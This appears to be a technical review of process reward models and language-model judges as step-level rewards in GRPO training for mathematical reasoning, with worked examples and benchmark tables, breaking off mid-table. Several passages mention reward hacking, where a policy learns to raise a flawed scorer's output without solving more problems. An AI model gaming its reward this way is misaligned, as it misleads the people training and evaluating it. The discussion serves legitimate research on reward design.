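# Step-by-step scores from language-model judges as rewards in reinforcement learning of reasoning

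## Group-relative training and what step scores add

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to teach a language model to reason. The policy, meaning the model under training, writes several solutions to the same problem. A program or another model scores them, and training updates the policy's weights to make the better ones more likely. In mathematics, the score is usually 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. This outcome reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it doesn't assess the reasoning that came before the answer. Alternatively, a second language model, the judge, can read the solution and score each step, and these step scores are used to build the reward.

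### From rewards to updates

Most work on step scores builds on group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect from each point in a solution. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G solutions to one problem, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and takes the group's own average as the expectation:

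A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

A_i is the advantage of solution i. Its sign determines whether training makes the solution more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the solution gets the same A_i.

If one solution in a group of eight is right, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right solution gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are right, each right solution gets +1 and each wrong one −1. A right solution therefore gets a larger advantage when fewer of the others are right.

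The update then works token by token. Let ρ be the probability that the new policy gives a token, divided by the probability under the policy that sampled it. GRPO maximises

min(ρ·A_i, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i),

averaged over the tokens of each solution and then over the group. The clip function holds ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. With a positive advantage, raising a token's probability pays only until ρ reaches 1+ε, which keeps any single update small. The objective also subtracts a penalty, the KL term, for drifting away from a fixed reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 solutions per problem and a weight of 0.04 on the penalty.

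If every solution in the group earns the same reward, each r_i equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the rewards. This happens often on hard problems. When each solution is right with probability p, the chance of it is p^G + (1−p)^G, which for a group of eight is under 1% at p = 0.5 and about 66% at p = 0.05.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured the share of problems on which a model earned no reward. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct model, it was 45.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 82.9% on the harder DAPO-MATH. One full pass of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model started only slightly lower, at 41.7% and 79.2%. For groups with no reward, only the KL term still affects the update, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that it can cause drift or even unlearning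 on hard problems.

The usual remedy is to discard groups whose solutions are all right or all wrong. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for instance, trains with DAPO, a GRPO variant that does this. Every remaining group has both right and wrong solutions to compare, but the policy learns nothing from problems it always fails.

### Four solutions to one problem

Suppose the task is to multiply 17 by 6, subtract 2 and halve the result. The right answer is 50. Here is a group of four solutions, each with three equally long steps, and a judge's verdict on every step (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).

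| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Verdicts | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 × 6 = 102 | 102 − 2 = 100 | Half of 100 is 50 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 17 × 6 = 102 | 102 − 2 = 98 | Recheck: 102 − 2 = 100, half is 50 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 17 × 6 = 102 | 102 − 2 = 100 | Half of 100 is 40 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 17 × 6 = 96 | 96 − 2 = 94 | Half of 94 is 47 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 |

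The mean reward is ½. The standard deviation is also ½ under the population formula, which divides by the number of solutions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula.

C's first two steps are identical to A's, but they get +1 in A and −1 in C because C made an error in its last step. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, where training penalises a good set-up for a last-step error. The opposite happens in B, where a wrong subtraction earns the same +1 as the correct steps. At the second step, A's +1 and C's −1 cancel, leaving B's +1, so the group's net effect there is to make "102 − 2 = 98" more likely.

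*FaithRL* (2026) criticizes outcome rewards for reinforcing wrong steps that happen to precede a right answer and for penalizing valid partial work. Right answers reached through faulty reasoning are not rare. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sampled right-answer solutions from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and checked the reasoning by hand. A substantial share contained errors, and the share grew with the difficulty of the problems.

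How much this matters over a whole training run is less clear, because a single group is a noisy sample. Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO with an outcome reward favours correct reasoning on average, given large enough groups and assuming that correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose half the solutions have correct reasoning, and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 30% of the flawed ones. The average reward is then 0.6, and the average advantage is +0.61 for correct reasoning and −0.61 for flawed reasoning.

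That partly answers the worry about B. But in the same example, each flawed solution that reaches the right answer still gets +0.82. The signal also shrinks as the gap between the two rates (90% and 30% here) narrows, so it is weak wherever bad reasoning works nearly as well as good reasoning. And in the theorem, a solution's reasoning is either correct or flawed as a whole, so there is no way to tell C's two good steps from its bad one.

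### What counts as a step, and what scores it

A step is a piece of a solution that gets its own score, and researchers split solutions in different ways. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, start a new step at each line break, while Zhang and colleagues start one at each blank line. Singh and colleagues split at five fixed token positions, wherever those fall in the argument. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that fixed rules can miss where the real decisions happen. The choice of rule also affects the verdicts. B's third step contains a correction and a division, and a judge can give only one score for both.

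A process reward model (PRM) is any model that produces step scores. Pan and colleagues distinguish two main designs. The first is a trained classifier, a language model whose output layer has been replaced by one that returns only a number. The second is a judge, which writes a critique that shows its reasons. Classifiers need training on labelled steps, which people labelled in the earliest work, whereas a general-purpose model can act as a judge with only a prompt.

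The designs can overlap. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) place a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability a language model assigns to each sign, rather than asking it for a written verdict. They then train a classifier on the result.

Even a careful judge may be unsure how to score Solution D. Its first step is wrong, but the arithmetic in the next two is correct (96 − 2 = 94, and half of 94 is 47). The scores are 0, 0, 0 if the judge checks whether each number is right for this problem, but 0, 1, 1 if it checks whether each step follows from the one before. Gadetsky and colleagues avoid this choice by predicting only the position of the first error, because they consider correctness ambiguous after it. Zhang and colleagues likewise delete everything after the first wrong step from their training data.

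### Merging the scores or keeping them apart

A dense reward is built from step scores instead of the final answer alone. Papers use "dense" for rewards built in two different ways, which causes much confusion.

A response-level reward merges the step scores into one number per solution, which then goes through the GRPO formula like any other reward. Agrawal and colleagues describe two common ways to merge the scores, which are to take the lowest or to multiply them all. With verdicts of 1 and 0, both rules give A a reward of 1 and the other three solutions 0. Averaging gives partial credit, so the rewards become 1, ⅔, ⅔ and 0.

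Step-level credit keeps the scores separate, so different steps of one solution can get different advantages. The simplest version applies the GRPO formula to all twelve verdicts at once. Their mean is 7/12, so every correct step gets an advantage of +0.85 and every wrong one gets −1.18.

| Solution | Outcome reward | Average verdict, merged | Verdicts kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 on every step | +1.15 on every step | +0.85, +0.85, +0.85 |
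| B | +1 on every step | +0.23 on every step | +0.85, −1.18, +0.85 |
| C | −1 on every step | +0.23 on every step | +0.85, +0.85, −1.18 |
| D | −1 on every step | −1.61 on every step | −1.18, −1.18, −1.18 |

Merging the step scores ranks A above B, and it can rank solutions in a group where every final answer is wrong. But it still pushes up B's bad subtraction along with the rest of B. Only the method in the last column pushes that step down. Neither method, as shown here, uses the final answer, so B and C tie in the middle column and get the same total credit in the last. Ranking B above C requires adding the outcome reward back in.

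Singh and colleagues call credit "dense" only if it varies within a solution. When every token of a solution shares one advantage, the update is a weighted sum of the solutions' gradients, and a response-level reward can change only the weights. Only dense credit can produce any other update. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a review of GRPO and its descendants, describes a method named SPO that assigns one advantage to each contiguous segment, which is longer than a token and shorter than a whole solution.

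Step-level credit can supplement the outcome reward rather than replace it. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) keeps the outcome advantage on the whole solution and adds a separate advantage at the first token of each proof step. Its step signal comes from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, so it doesn't depend on a fallible judge. For ordinary written mathematics, *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) changes the reward only when the final answer is wrong. It rewards the part before the first error and penalises what comes after. This would fix the problem with C but leave B unchanged.

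Agrawal and colleagues are even more cautious about using step scores. Their method, VeriGate, runs plain GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses a PRM only when every answer is wrong. It would therefore ignore the verdicts on the four solutions above. If the group were only C and D, plain GRPO would give every step zero, while VeriGate would give each step the sum of the scores from that step to the end, which is 2, 1, 0 for C and 0, 0, 0 for D. After normalisation, C's steps get +1.96, +0.65 and −0.65, and each of D's gets −0.65, so training would favour C's first two steps.

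Agrawal and colleagues are cautious about the PRM's scores because the product of step scores matched correctness reasonably well on an easier benchmark but much worse on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions scored low. A policy trained directly on such a score can learn to raise it without solving more problems, which is known as reward hacking. They report that VeriGate raised average accuracy over six benchmarks by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

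### Two meanings of a step score

A score of 1 on a step can mean either that the step is correct or that the policy is likely to reach the right answer from there. Researchers have trained models to give each kind of score and called them all process reward models (PRMs).

The second quantity, the Monte-Carlo step value, needs no judge. It is the share of continuations, sampled from the solution up to a given step, that end with the right answer. Zhang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and insist that the value is a forecast that depends on the quality of the model writing them. That model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one.

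B's second step scores differently under the two meanings. "102 − 2 = 98" is false, so a judge of correctness gives it 0. But suppose the policy often rechecks its arithmetic, and perhaps seven of eight continuations succeed after the first step and six of eight after the mistake. The wrong step then has a Monte-Carlo value of 0.75. Setlur and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which a solution restates the question. The restatement is correct but doesn't change the chance of success.

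Setlur and colleagues conclude that a step's reward should be the change in the chance of success, which they call progress. B's mistake would get −0.125 and the restatement 0. They prefer the change to the value itself because the value also reflects everything before the step. In one of their examples, ranking by value puts a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 above one that raises it by 0.20, because the first step started from a better position. They also argue that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer, and that scoring each step for correctness could discourage useful exploration.

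If the continuations come from the policy itself, rewarding progress gives the same expected update as the outcome reward alone, because averaging over many sampled solutions already credits steps by how much they help. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different model, the prover. It must not be too strong, because if it succeeds from any step, its success rate doesn't distinguish good steps from useless ones. The equivalence also means that outcome-only training, given enough samples, identifies which steps help. But however long it runs, it gives the policy no incentive to avoid an error that the policy reliably repairs. A judge of correctness penalises that error every time. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the aim is sound reasoning or right answers.

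In practice the two kinds of score agree on many solutions. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DuaShepherd*, compared learned scores of each kind on solutions to competition problems and found a correlation of 0.712 among the correct solutions but only 0.392 among the incorrect ones. Some of that disagreement may be error in the scoring models. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the only solutions available for step scoring are incorrect ones, where the two kinds of score agree least.

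What a step score means also determines how the scores can be combined. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, Zhang and colleagues consider the product or the minimum a reasonable summary of the solution. Monte Carlo values already estimate the chance of reaching a correct final answer from each step, so multiplying them counts that chance repeatedly. When Zhang and colleagues used PRMs to pick the best of several finished solutions, those trained on Monte Carlo values did best using only the last step's score, while those trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or the minimum. The last step usually contains the final answer, so a PRM that uses only that step's score is in effect scoring outcomes.

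## Human step labels and how judges compare with them

People scored the steps in the first experiments, which teams at DeepMind and OpenAI published in 2022 and 2023 respectively, and researchers still test judges against human labels. Later papers often cite the two studies together as evidence for rewarding each step, but only the DeepMind team trained a policy with its labels. The OpenAI team used its labels to pick the best of many finished solutions.

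### The first step labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports two kinds of error for a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right answers whose solution has at least one step that human raters judged wrong. In one example, the model gets the right number of face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

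Annotators received the problem, a reference solution and the policy's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. Every step before the marked one counts as correct, and the marked step and all later steps count as incorrect. Solution B from the previous section would get 1, 0, 0 under this rule, even though its third step repairs the mistake.

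The data set was small, with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The team had already dropped about a fifth of its data because some annotators disagreed too often with others and some problems were ambiguous. To make the most of the budget, it labelled only solutions to problems on which the policy's most common answer was wrong.

The team then trained two scoring models that each give a probability after every step. The step-labelled model learned from the human labels. The outcome-labelled model learned from automatic labels, which mark every step as correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if the answer is wrong. Because there were so few human labels, the step-labelled model started from the outcome-labelled model's weights, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

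In this design, human annotators label each step by whether all the steps so far are correct. The score after the last step therefore applies to the whole solution, and there is no need to combine the step scores by taking their product or minimum. At test time, the team sampled 96 solutions per problem and added up the scores of those that shared a final answer. It chose the answer with the highest total, then the highest-scoring solution that gave that answer.

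The team trained the policy with expert iteration, which is simpler than GRPO. It generates many candidates, keeps the good ones and fine-tunes the policy to imitate them, but doesn't train the policy to avoid bad ones. With the step-labelled model, the team sampled 96 candidates for each step and continued from the one that scored highest. With the outcome-labelled model, it sampled 96 whole solutions and kept the one that scored highest. A third version used no scoring model and kept a solution if its final answer was correct.

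The table shows the results for policies that had first learned to imitate human-written solutions.

| Reinforcement | How the final solution was chosen | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| None | Outcome-labelled model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| None | Step-labelled model | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Right final answers | Outcome-labelled model | 3.7% | 14.2% |
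| Outcome-labelled model | Outcome-labelled model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Step-labelled model | Step-labelled model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

Using either scoring model to choose among solutions helped a lot, but the human labels barely improved on the labels that needed no human annotation. The trace error rates are also very noisy. The 3.5% rate would be 0.5% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 6.5% if one rater were enough.

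The last column mixes two effects, since the scoring model both trained the policy and chose the solution. Uesato and colleagues also tested the policies alone, generating one solution per problem and always taking the most likely next token. The final-answer error was 41.1% without reinforcement learning, 35.0% after training on right answers, 34.4% after training with the step-labelled model and 31.2% after training with the outcome-labelled model. Training with human step labels was therefore hardly better than training on final answers. The labels may not be the reason, because the team also selected step by step when training with the step-labelled model, but by whole solution with the outcome-labelled one. When it selected step by step at test time, final-answer error rose by 1 to 2 percentage points.

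The outcome-labelled model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the free outcome labels worked so well because a model can recognise a wrong step more easily than it can work out the final answer, so a model trained to predict the outcome ends up checking steps. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics like GSM8K, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

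Feedback on steps mattered more for policies that had never trained on human-written solutions. One such policy, reinforced only for right answers, had a final-answer error of 23.5% under majority voting, close to the 22.3% in the first row of the table. But its trace error was 19.8%, compared with 11.4% in that row. Choosing its solutions with the outcome-labelled model lowered the trace error to 12.4%, and using that model for the reinforcement as well lowered it to 5.5%. Final answers were enough to teach the policy to answer correctly, and they take only one to four tokens of supervision per problem, compared with hundreds for a written solution. Sound reasoning required feedback on the steps, but this could come from the outcome-labelled model instead of people.

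### PRM800K

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved from school arithmetic to the competition problems in MATH. Their data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, roughly 80 times as many labels as the DeepMind set. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or, in ambiguous cases, neutral. For most of the data, they stopped labelling at the first mistake.

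Because annotators' time was limited, the team mostly showed them solutions that the current PRM scored highly but whose final answer was wrong. Such a solution must contain a mistake that the PRM failed to detect, so labeling its steps is likely to improve the PRM. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM supplied the labels instead of humans, choosing solutions at random needed about 2.6 times as many labels for the same result.

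The PRM learned to predict the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. One doubtful step can therefore lower the score sharply. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.5, the score falls to 0.42. Longer solutions also tend to score lower, since twenty steps at 0.98 each give only 0.67.

For each of 500 test problems, the team took up to 1,860 solutions from one fixed policy and used each method to pick one. The PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting. The two trained models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller, controlled comparison in which the large PRM supplied the labels. Training on step labels also gave better results in that comparison.

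This is a much larger gain than the DeepMind team found. Two likely reasons are the number of labels and the difficulty of the problems. Labels based on final answers are wrong whenever a flawed solution reaches the right answer, which happens more often on competition problems than on school arithmetic.

The experiment didn't train the policy, though, and ranking solutions is easier than providing a reward for training. A ranker only has to score solutions from a fixed policy, whereas a policy trained on a reward can also learn to exploit its flaws, which is known as reward hacking. Later work, including PURE, did use models trained on PRM800K in reinforcement learning.

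### How closely judges match people

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges against human labels on 3,400 solutions. Twelve open models wrote the solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Within each set, half of the final answers are right. The judge must name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. The benchmark ignores any steps after the first error, which avoids the ambiguity of Solution D in the previous section.

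The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an exam for the job. They still hesitated on hard problems, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution, which contributed to an overall loss of about 30% of solutions.

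The first three annotators often disagreed even on the solutions that remained in the benchmark. They agreed on 95.9% of the flawless GSM8K solutions, but on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The labels are therefore least certain for the hardest problems, and the discarded solutions may have been even harder to label.

The labels also show that, among solutions with a right answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. An outcome reward would have given these flawed solutions full credit. The low share on GSM8K helps explain why free labels worked so well for the DeepMind team.

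A judge's score on ProcessBench combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step, and b the share of flawless solutions that it accepts. Then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

F1 stays low unless both a and b are high. A judge that accepts everything has b = 100% but a = 0, so its F1 is 0. The PRM800K-trained model in the table below has a = 29.8% and b = 86.1% on Omni-MATH, which gives an F1 of 44.3.

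Each accuracy in the table is a plain average over the four problem sets, calculated from the detailed results in Zhang and colleagues' study of PRMs. The F1 column averages the four sets' F1 scores. Math-Shepherd is an earlier PRM trained on Monte-Carlo step values.

| Scoring model | First error found | Flawless solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | 20% | 79% | 31.5 |
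| PRM trained on PRM800K, 7 billion | 42% | 90% | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | 46% | 93% | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 54% | 73% | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview as judge | 69% | 74% | 71.5 |
| o1-mini as judge | 82% | 95% | 87.9 |

GPT-4o has an F1 score of 61.9, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels. GPT-4o finds more of the errors, but it also rejects 27% of the flawless solutions, compared with about 10% for the PRM. F1 gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, but they harm training differently, because a missed error leaves a wrong step rewarded while a false alarm penalises good work. F1 alone is therefore not enough to tell which model would make the better reward.

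Reasoning models such as QwQ and o1-mini, which write out a long analysis before they answer, do much better. Zheng and colleagues credit this extra thinking for the advantage of judges over PRMs that return only a number. Small models do much worse. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 32.6, about half the score of the 72-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 5.1. For the open models, these figures already reflect a majority vote over eight critiques, which takes a lot of compute in reinforcement learning because the judge has to read every solution the policy samples.

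These scores date from 2024. Language models have become far better at mathematics since then, so 87.9 is better read as a lower bound for the best judges of 2026. Small PRMs have made less progress. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) presents a training method that improves on an ordinary supervised PRM by 9.2% on ProcessBench, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Zhang and colleagues released in January 2025, still has the best overall result in the paper's comparison. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) also describes finding the first error as still difficult.

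The benchmark also becomes less informative as judges improve, because a strong judge that disagrees with a label may be right. At least three people agreed on each label with a reference solution to consult, whereas the judges get only the problem and the solution to be checked. Even so, Zheng and colleagues accept that some labels may be wrong, especially on the harder problems.

### Human, judge and Monte Carlo labels as training data

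A judge can also label training data for a smaller PRM, which allows a direct comparison between the judge's labels and human ones. Zhang and colleagues trained four PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained two on the same 860,000 solutions, one with labels from a judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and the other with Monte Carlo step values. They trained the third on the 440,000 solutions of the Math-Shepherd data set, which also have Monte Carlo labels, and the fourth on the human-labelled PRM800K, which had 264,000 samples after they removed overlaps with the test problems.

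Each PRM was tested on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions, ranked by the product of their step scores.

| Labels | Samples | Best of eight, average accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, own data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge, own data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

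The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, although it used the least data. Its training set, PRM800K, contains only MATH problems, but it also did best on harder sets. On OlympiadBench, it scored 50.7, compared with 39.4 with judge labels and 19.4 with Monte Carlo labels on the team's own data. Monte Carlo labels gave the highest score only on GSM8K, the easiest set.

The order of the last three rows reverses when the PRMs choose among finished solutions, though the differences are small and none of the four PRMs beats a majority vote (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the test, which checks only the final answer, so a PRM loses points for correctly marking down a right answer with faulty reasoning and gains them for overlooking the fault. They also found that for four openly available PRMs, including Math-Shepherd, the lowest step score fell on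 the last step in more than 40% of solutions. When solutions are ranked by the minimum or product of their step scores, such a PRM's ranking often depends more on the final answer than on the reasoning.

To test this more directly, Zhang and colleagues took the ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The PRM trained on PRM800K found the error in 38.2% of them on average, compared with 3.8% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd data. An outcome reward would accept all of these solutions, so this is perhaps the best evidence that human labels add information beyond the final answer. However, the PRM trained on PRM800K still missed most of the errors.

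Only the judge's labels and the Monte Carlo labels on the team's own data give a controlled comparison, because they cover the same solutions. PRM800K differs from both in its problems, its solutions and the policy that wrote them, so its lead may not be due to human labelling alone. The PRM trained on the judge's labels also scores lower on ProcessBench than the judge itself. The PRM scores 46.5, while the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores 61.2 when prompted directly with a vote over eight critiques, which is higher than the PRM trained on human labels.

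Zhang and colleagues recovered much of that loss by keeping a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels placed the first error at the same step. In the Monte Carlo labeling, they called a step wrong only if none of eight continuations reached the right answer. Requiring more successes before counting a step as correct gave worse PRMs.

If six of eight continuations still reach the right answer after Solution B's wrong subtraction, the Monte Carlo label for that step is "correct" while the judge's is "wrong", so the filter removes B from the training data. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, but a PRM trained on those performed about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

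The team's released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models use the same filter. The 7-billion-parameter model scores 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter model scores 78.3. The smaller model was trained without any human step labels, yet it beats both the judge that helped label its data and the PRM of the same size trained on PRM800K. It also finds the error in 53.9% of the flawed solutions that reach the right answer. This is surprising because the filter should remove most such solutions from the training data, for the same reason that it removes B.

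*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* takes the strength of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in its comparison as a sign that step annotations remain important, but machines produced that model's annotations. The quality of the annotations matters more than whether people or machines produced them, and a PRM trained on cruder pseudo-labels has a very low F1 in the same comparison.

### A judge and a PRM800K model as rewards in GRPO

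ProcessBench measures whether a scoring model finds errors, not whether it trains a better policy. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested a PRM trained on PRM800K and a judge in the same GRPO set-up. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind the label comparison.) For training problems, they rewrote programming-contest tasks as everyday stories ending in a question. Each problem came with a correct program, which they could run to record the intermediate results that a sound solution should reach.

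The judge, a Qwen3-4B model, receives the policy's solution and these reference results, and decides how far the solution got. The reward is

r = k / K,

where K is the number of reference steps and k the number that the solution completed correctly. A solution that gets three of five steps right earns 0.6. The judge doesn't have to decide whether a step is valid from scratch. It only has to match the solution against known intermediate results, which is a much easier task than ProcessBench sets.

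The PRM, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fine-tuned on PRM800K, scores steps without a reference, and its lowest step score becomes the reward. Another run used the Math-Shepherd PRM, and another used an ordinary outcome reward. The policy marked the start of each step so that the PRMs could score it. All four rewards apply to the whole response.

The two merging rules treat partial work differently. Suppose the reference results for the multiplication problem in the previous section are 102, 100 and 50. The judge would presumably give solutions A and B a reward of 1, since B gets to 100 after correcting itself, and it would give C ⅔ and D 0. The advantages are then +0.82 for A and B, 0 for C and −1.63 for D. Under the minimum, only A earned a reward, so C got no credit for its two good steps.

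The policy was Qwen3-8B, which generated eight solutions per problem. Zhang, Liao and colleagues compared all runs at training step 190 and averaged the results of six rounds of testing. One of the six benchmarks in the general-reasoning average, also shown separately in the table, consists of held-out problems made in the same way as the training set.

| Reward | General reasoning | Held-out story problems | Mathematics | Code |
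|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.2 | 41.2 | 66.7 | 44.6 |
| Outcome reward | 63.8 | 52.2 | 69.4 | 48.0 |
| Judge with reference steps | 65.2 | 54.5 | 70.5 | 47.5 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 61.4 | 43.8 | 67.4 | 45.2 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 62.1 | 43.9 | 65.3 | 46.0 |

The PRM trained on human labels did worse than the plain outcome reward in every column. On the held-out problems, it raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while the outcome reward raised it by 11.0. The Math-Shepherd PRM left the policy worse at mathematics than before training. Zhang, Liao and colleagues attribute this to the PRMs' training data, which consists of mathematical derivations and doesn't prepare them for story problems about sorting records or tracking a changing state. This explanation fits the results on MATH, the source of PRM800K's problems, where the PRM800K run reached 80.5, close to the outcome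 reward's 81.0.

The judge's advantage over the outcome reward is much smaller, at 1.4 points in general reasoning and 1.1 in mathematics, and the judge did slightly worse on code. About 70% of the net difference in general reasoning comes from a 5.9-point gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most of the mathematics gain comes from AIME, where the 3.3-point difference amounts to two of 60 problems. Repeated testing reduces the noise from sampling answers, but it can't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

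The choice of training problems also favoured the outcome reward. The team kept problems that the untrained policy solved in one to seven of eight attempts, and preferred those it solved about half the time. Groups with only wrong answers were therefore rare at the start, and these are where partial credit should help most. The judge's advantage might have been larger on harder problems.

The experiment can't show whether a judge is better than human labels, because the two runs differ in the kind of scoring model, the rule for merging scores and, above all, access to reference steps. The PRM trained on PRM800K had to assess unfamiliar problems without a reference, while the judge was given the intermediate results. To separate these effects, one could run the same judge without the reference, or give the PRM ordinary mathematics problems and average its scores.

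*The Imitation Game* attributes the judge's success to exact signals from running code, which it contrasts with a fallible external model. The intermediate results are exact, but the reward described in the paper's appendix still depends on a 4-billion-parameter model to match them to the solution. The reward also ties credit to one particular program, so a policy that solves the problem in another valid way may never produce the expected intermediate results, and the judge may then mark it down.

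### What human labels still offer

The strongest reason to collect human labels is now to test PRMs. PRMs trained without human labels can beat PRMs trained on PRM800K, but it took a human-labeled benchmark, ProcessBench, to show this. A test that treated a judge's verdicts as the truth would miss errors that the judge and the PRM share.

Uesato and colleagues stress another advantage of human ratings. If a person rates each step on its merits, the policy gains nothing from a step that only serves to influence later ratings. This advantage depends on the rater understanding the step, so it weakens as problems get harder. The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level training and still needed reference solutions.

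That also makes labels expensive. Three to five experts labelled each ProcessBench solution, and the team discarded almost a third of the results. Zhang and colleagues say researchers turned to automatic labels because careful annotation is prohibitively expensive. Reinforcement learning needs even more labels. The GRPO runs in *The Imitation Game* used 128 problems per batch and eight solutions for each, so every batch had 1,024 new solutions, about two-thirds as many as the DeepMind team's whole labelled set. People can't label that fast, so in practice a model trained on their past labels has to replace them.

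The labels also have narrow coverage. The two original data sets contain only mathematics, and the results on story problems suggest how badly a PRM can do outside the subject it was trained on. The labels provide little information about the steps after a solution's first mistake, because the DeepMind set marks them all as incorrect and most of PRM800K leaves them unlabeled. Neither set gives useful guidance to a policy that notices and repairs an error, as in Solution B. This matters more for reasoning models, which often check and revise their work, than it did for the models of 2022.

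The labelled solutions also stay fixed while the policy changes. Those in PRM800K all came from a single model family, and the policy's solutions look less like them as training goes on. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang warn that such a mismatch, like bias, leaves a PRM open to reward hacking. The early evidence is less worrying. When the DeepMind team started from a policy trained on human-written solutions, the team kept the same scoring model through all five rounds of reinforcement, because updating the model had made no significant difference in preliminary tests. But in those rounds the policy was only trained to imitate the best-scoring solutions to school problems, which put less pressure on the scoring model than a long GRPO run would.

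## DeepSeekMath and PURE: adding step scores or taking the lowest

Step-level credit needs a rule that turns a solution's step scores into advantages for its tokens. DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, also proposed a rule that adds the scores up. A year later, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues argued in *Stop Summation* (2025) that adding them up is the main reason policies learn to exploit PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead.

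### Adding up the scores

The process-supervised variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* starts with a PRM that scores every step of every solution in the group. The GRPO formula, applied to all these scores at once, turns each score r into a normalised score r̃. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the solution. For a token in step k of a solution with K steps,

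A_k = r̃_k + r̃_(k+1) + … + r̃_K.

Later scores count and earlier ones don't, because a step can affect only what comes after it.

For the four solutions from the first section, a correct step again normalises to +0.845 and a wrong one to −1.183, which gives these sums:

| Solution | Verdicts | Final answer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | Right | +2.54 | +1.69 | +0.85 |
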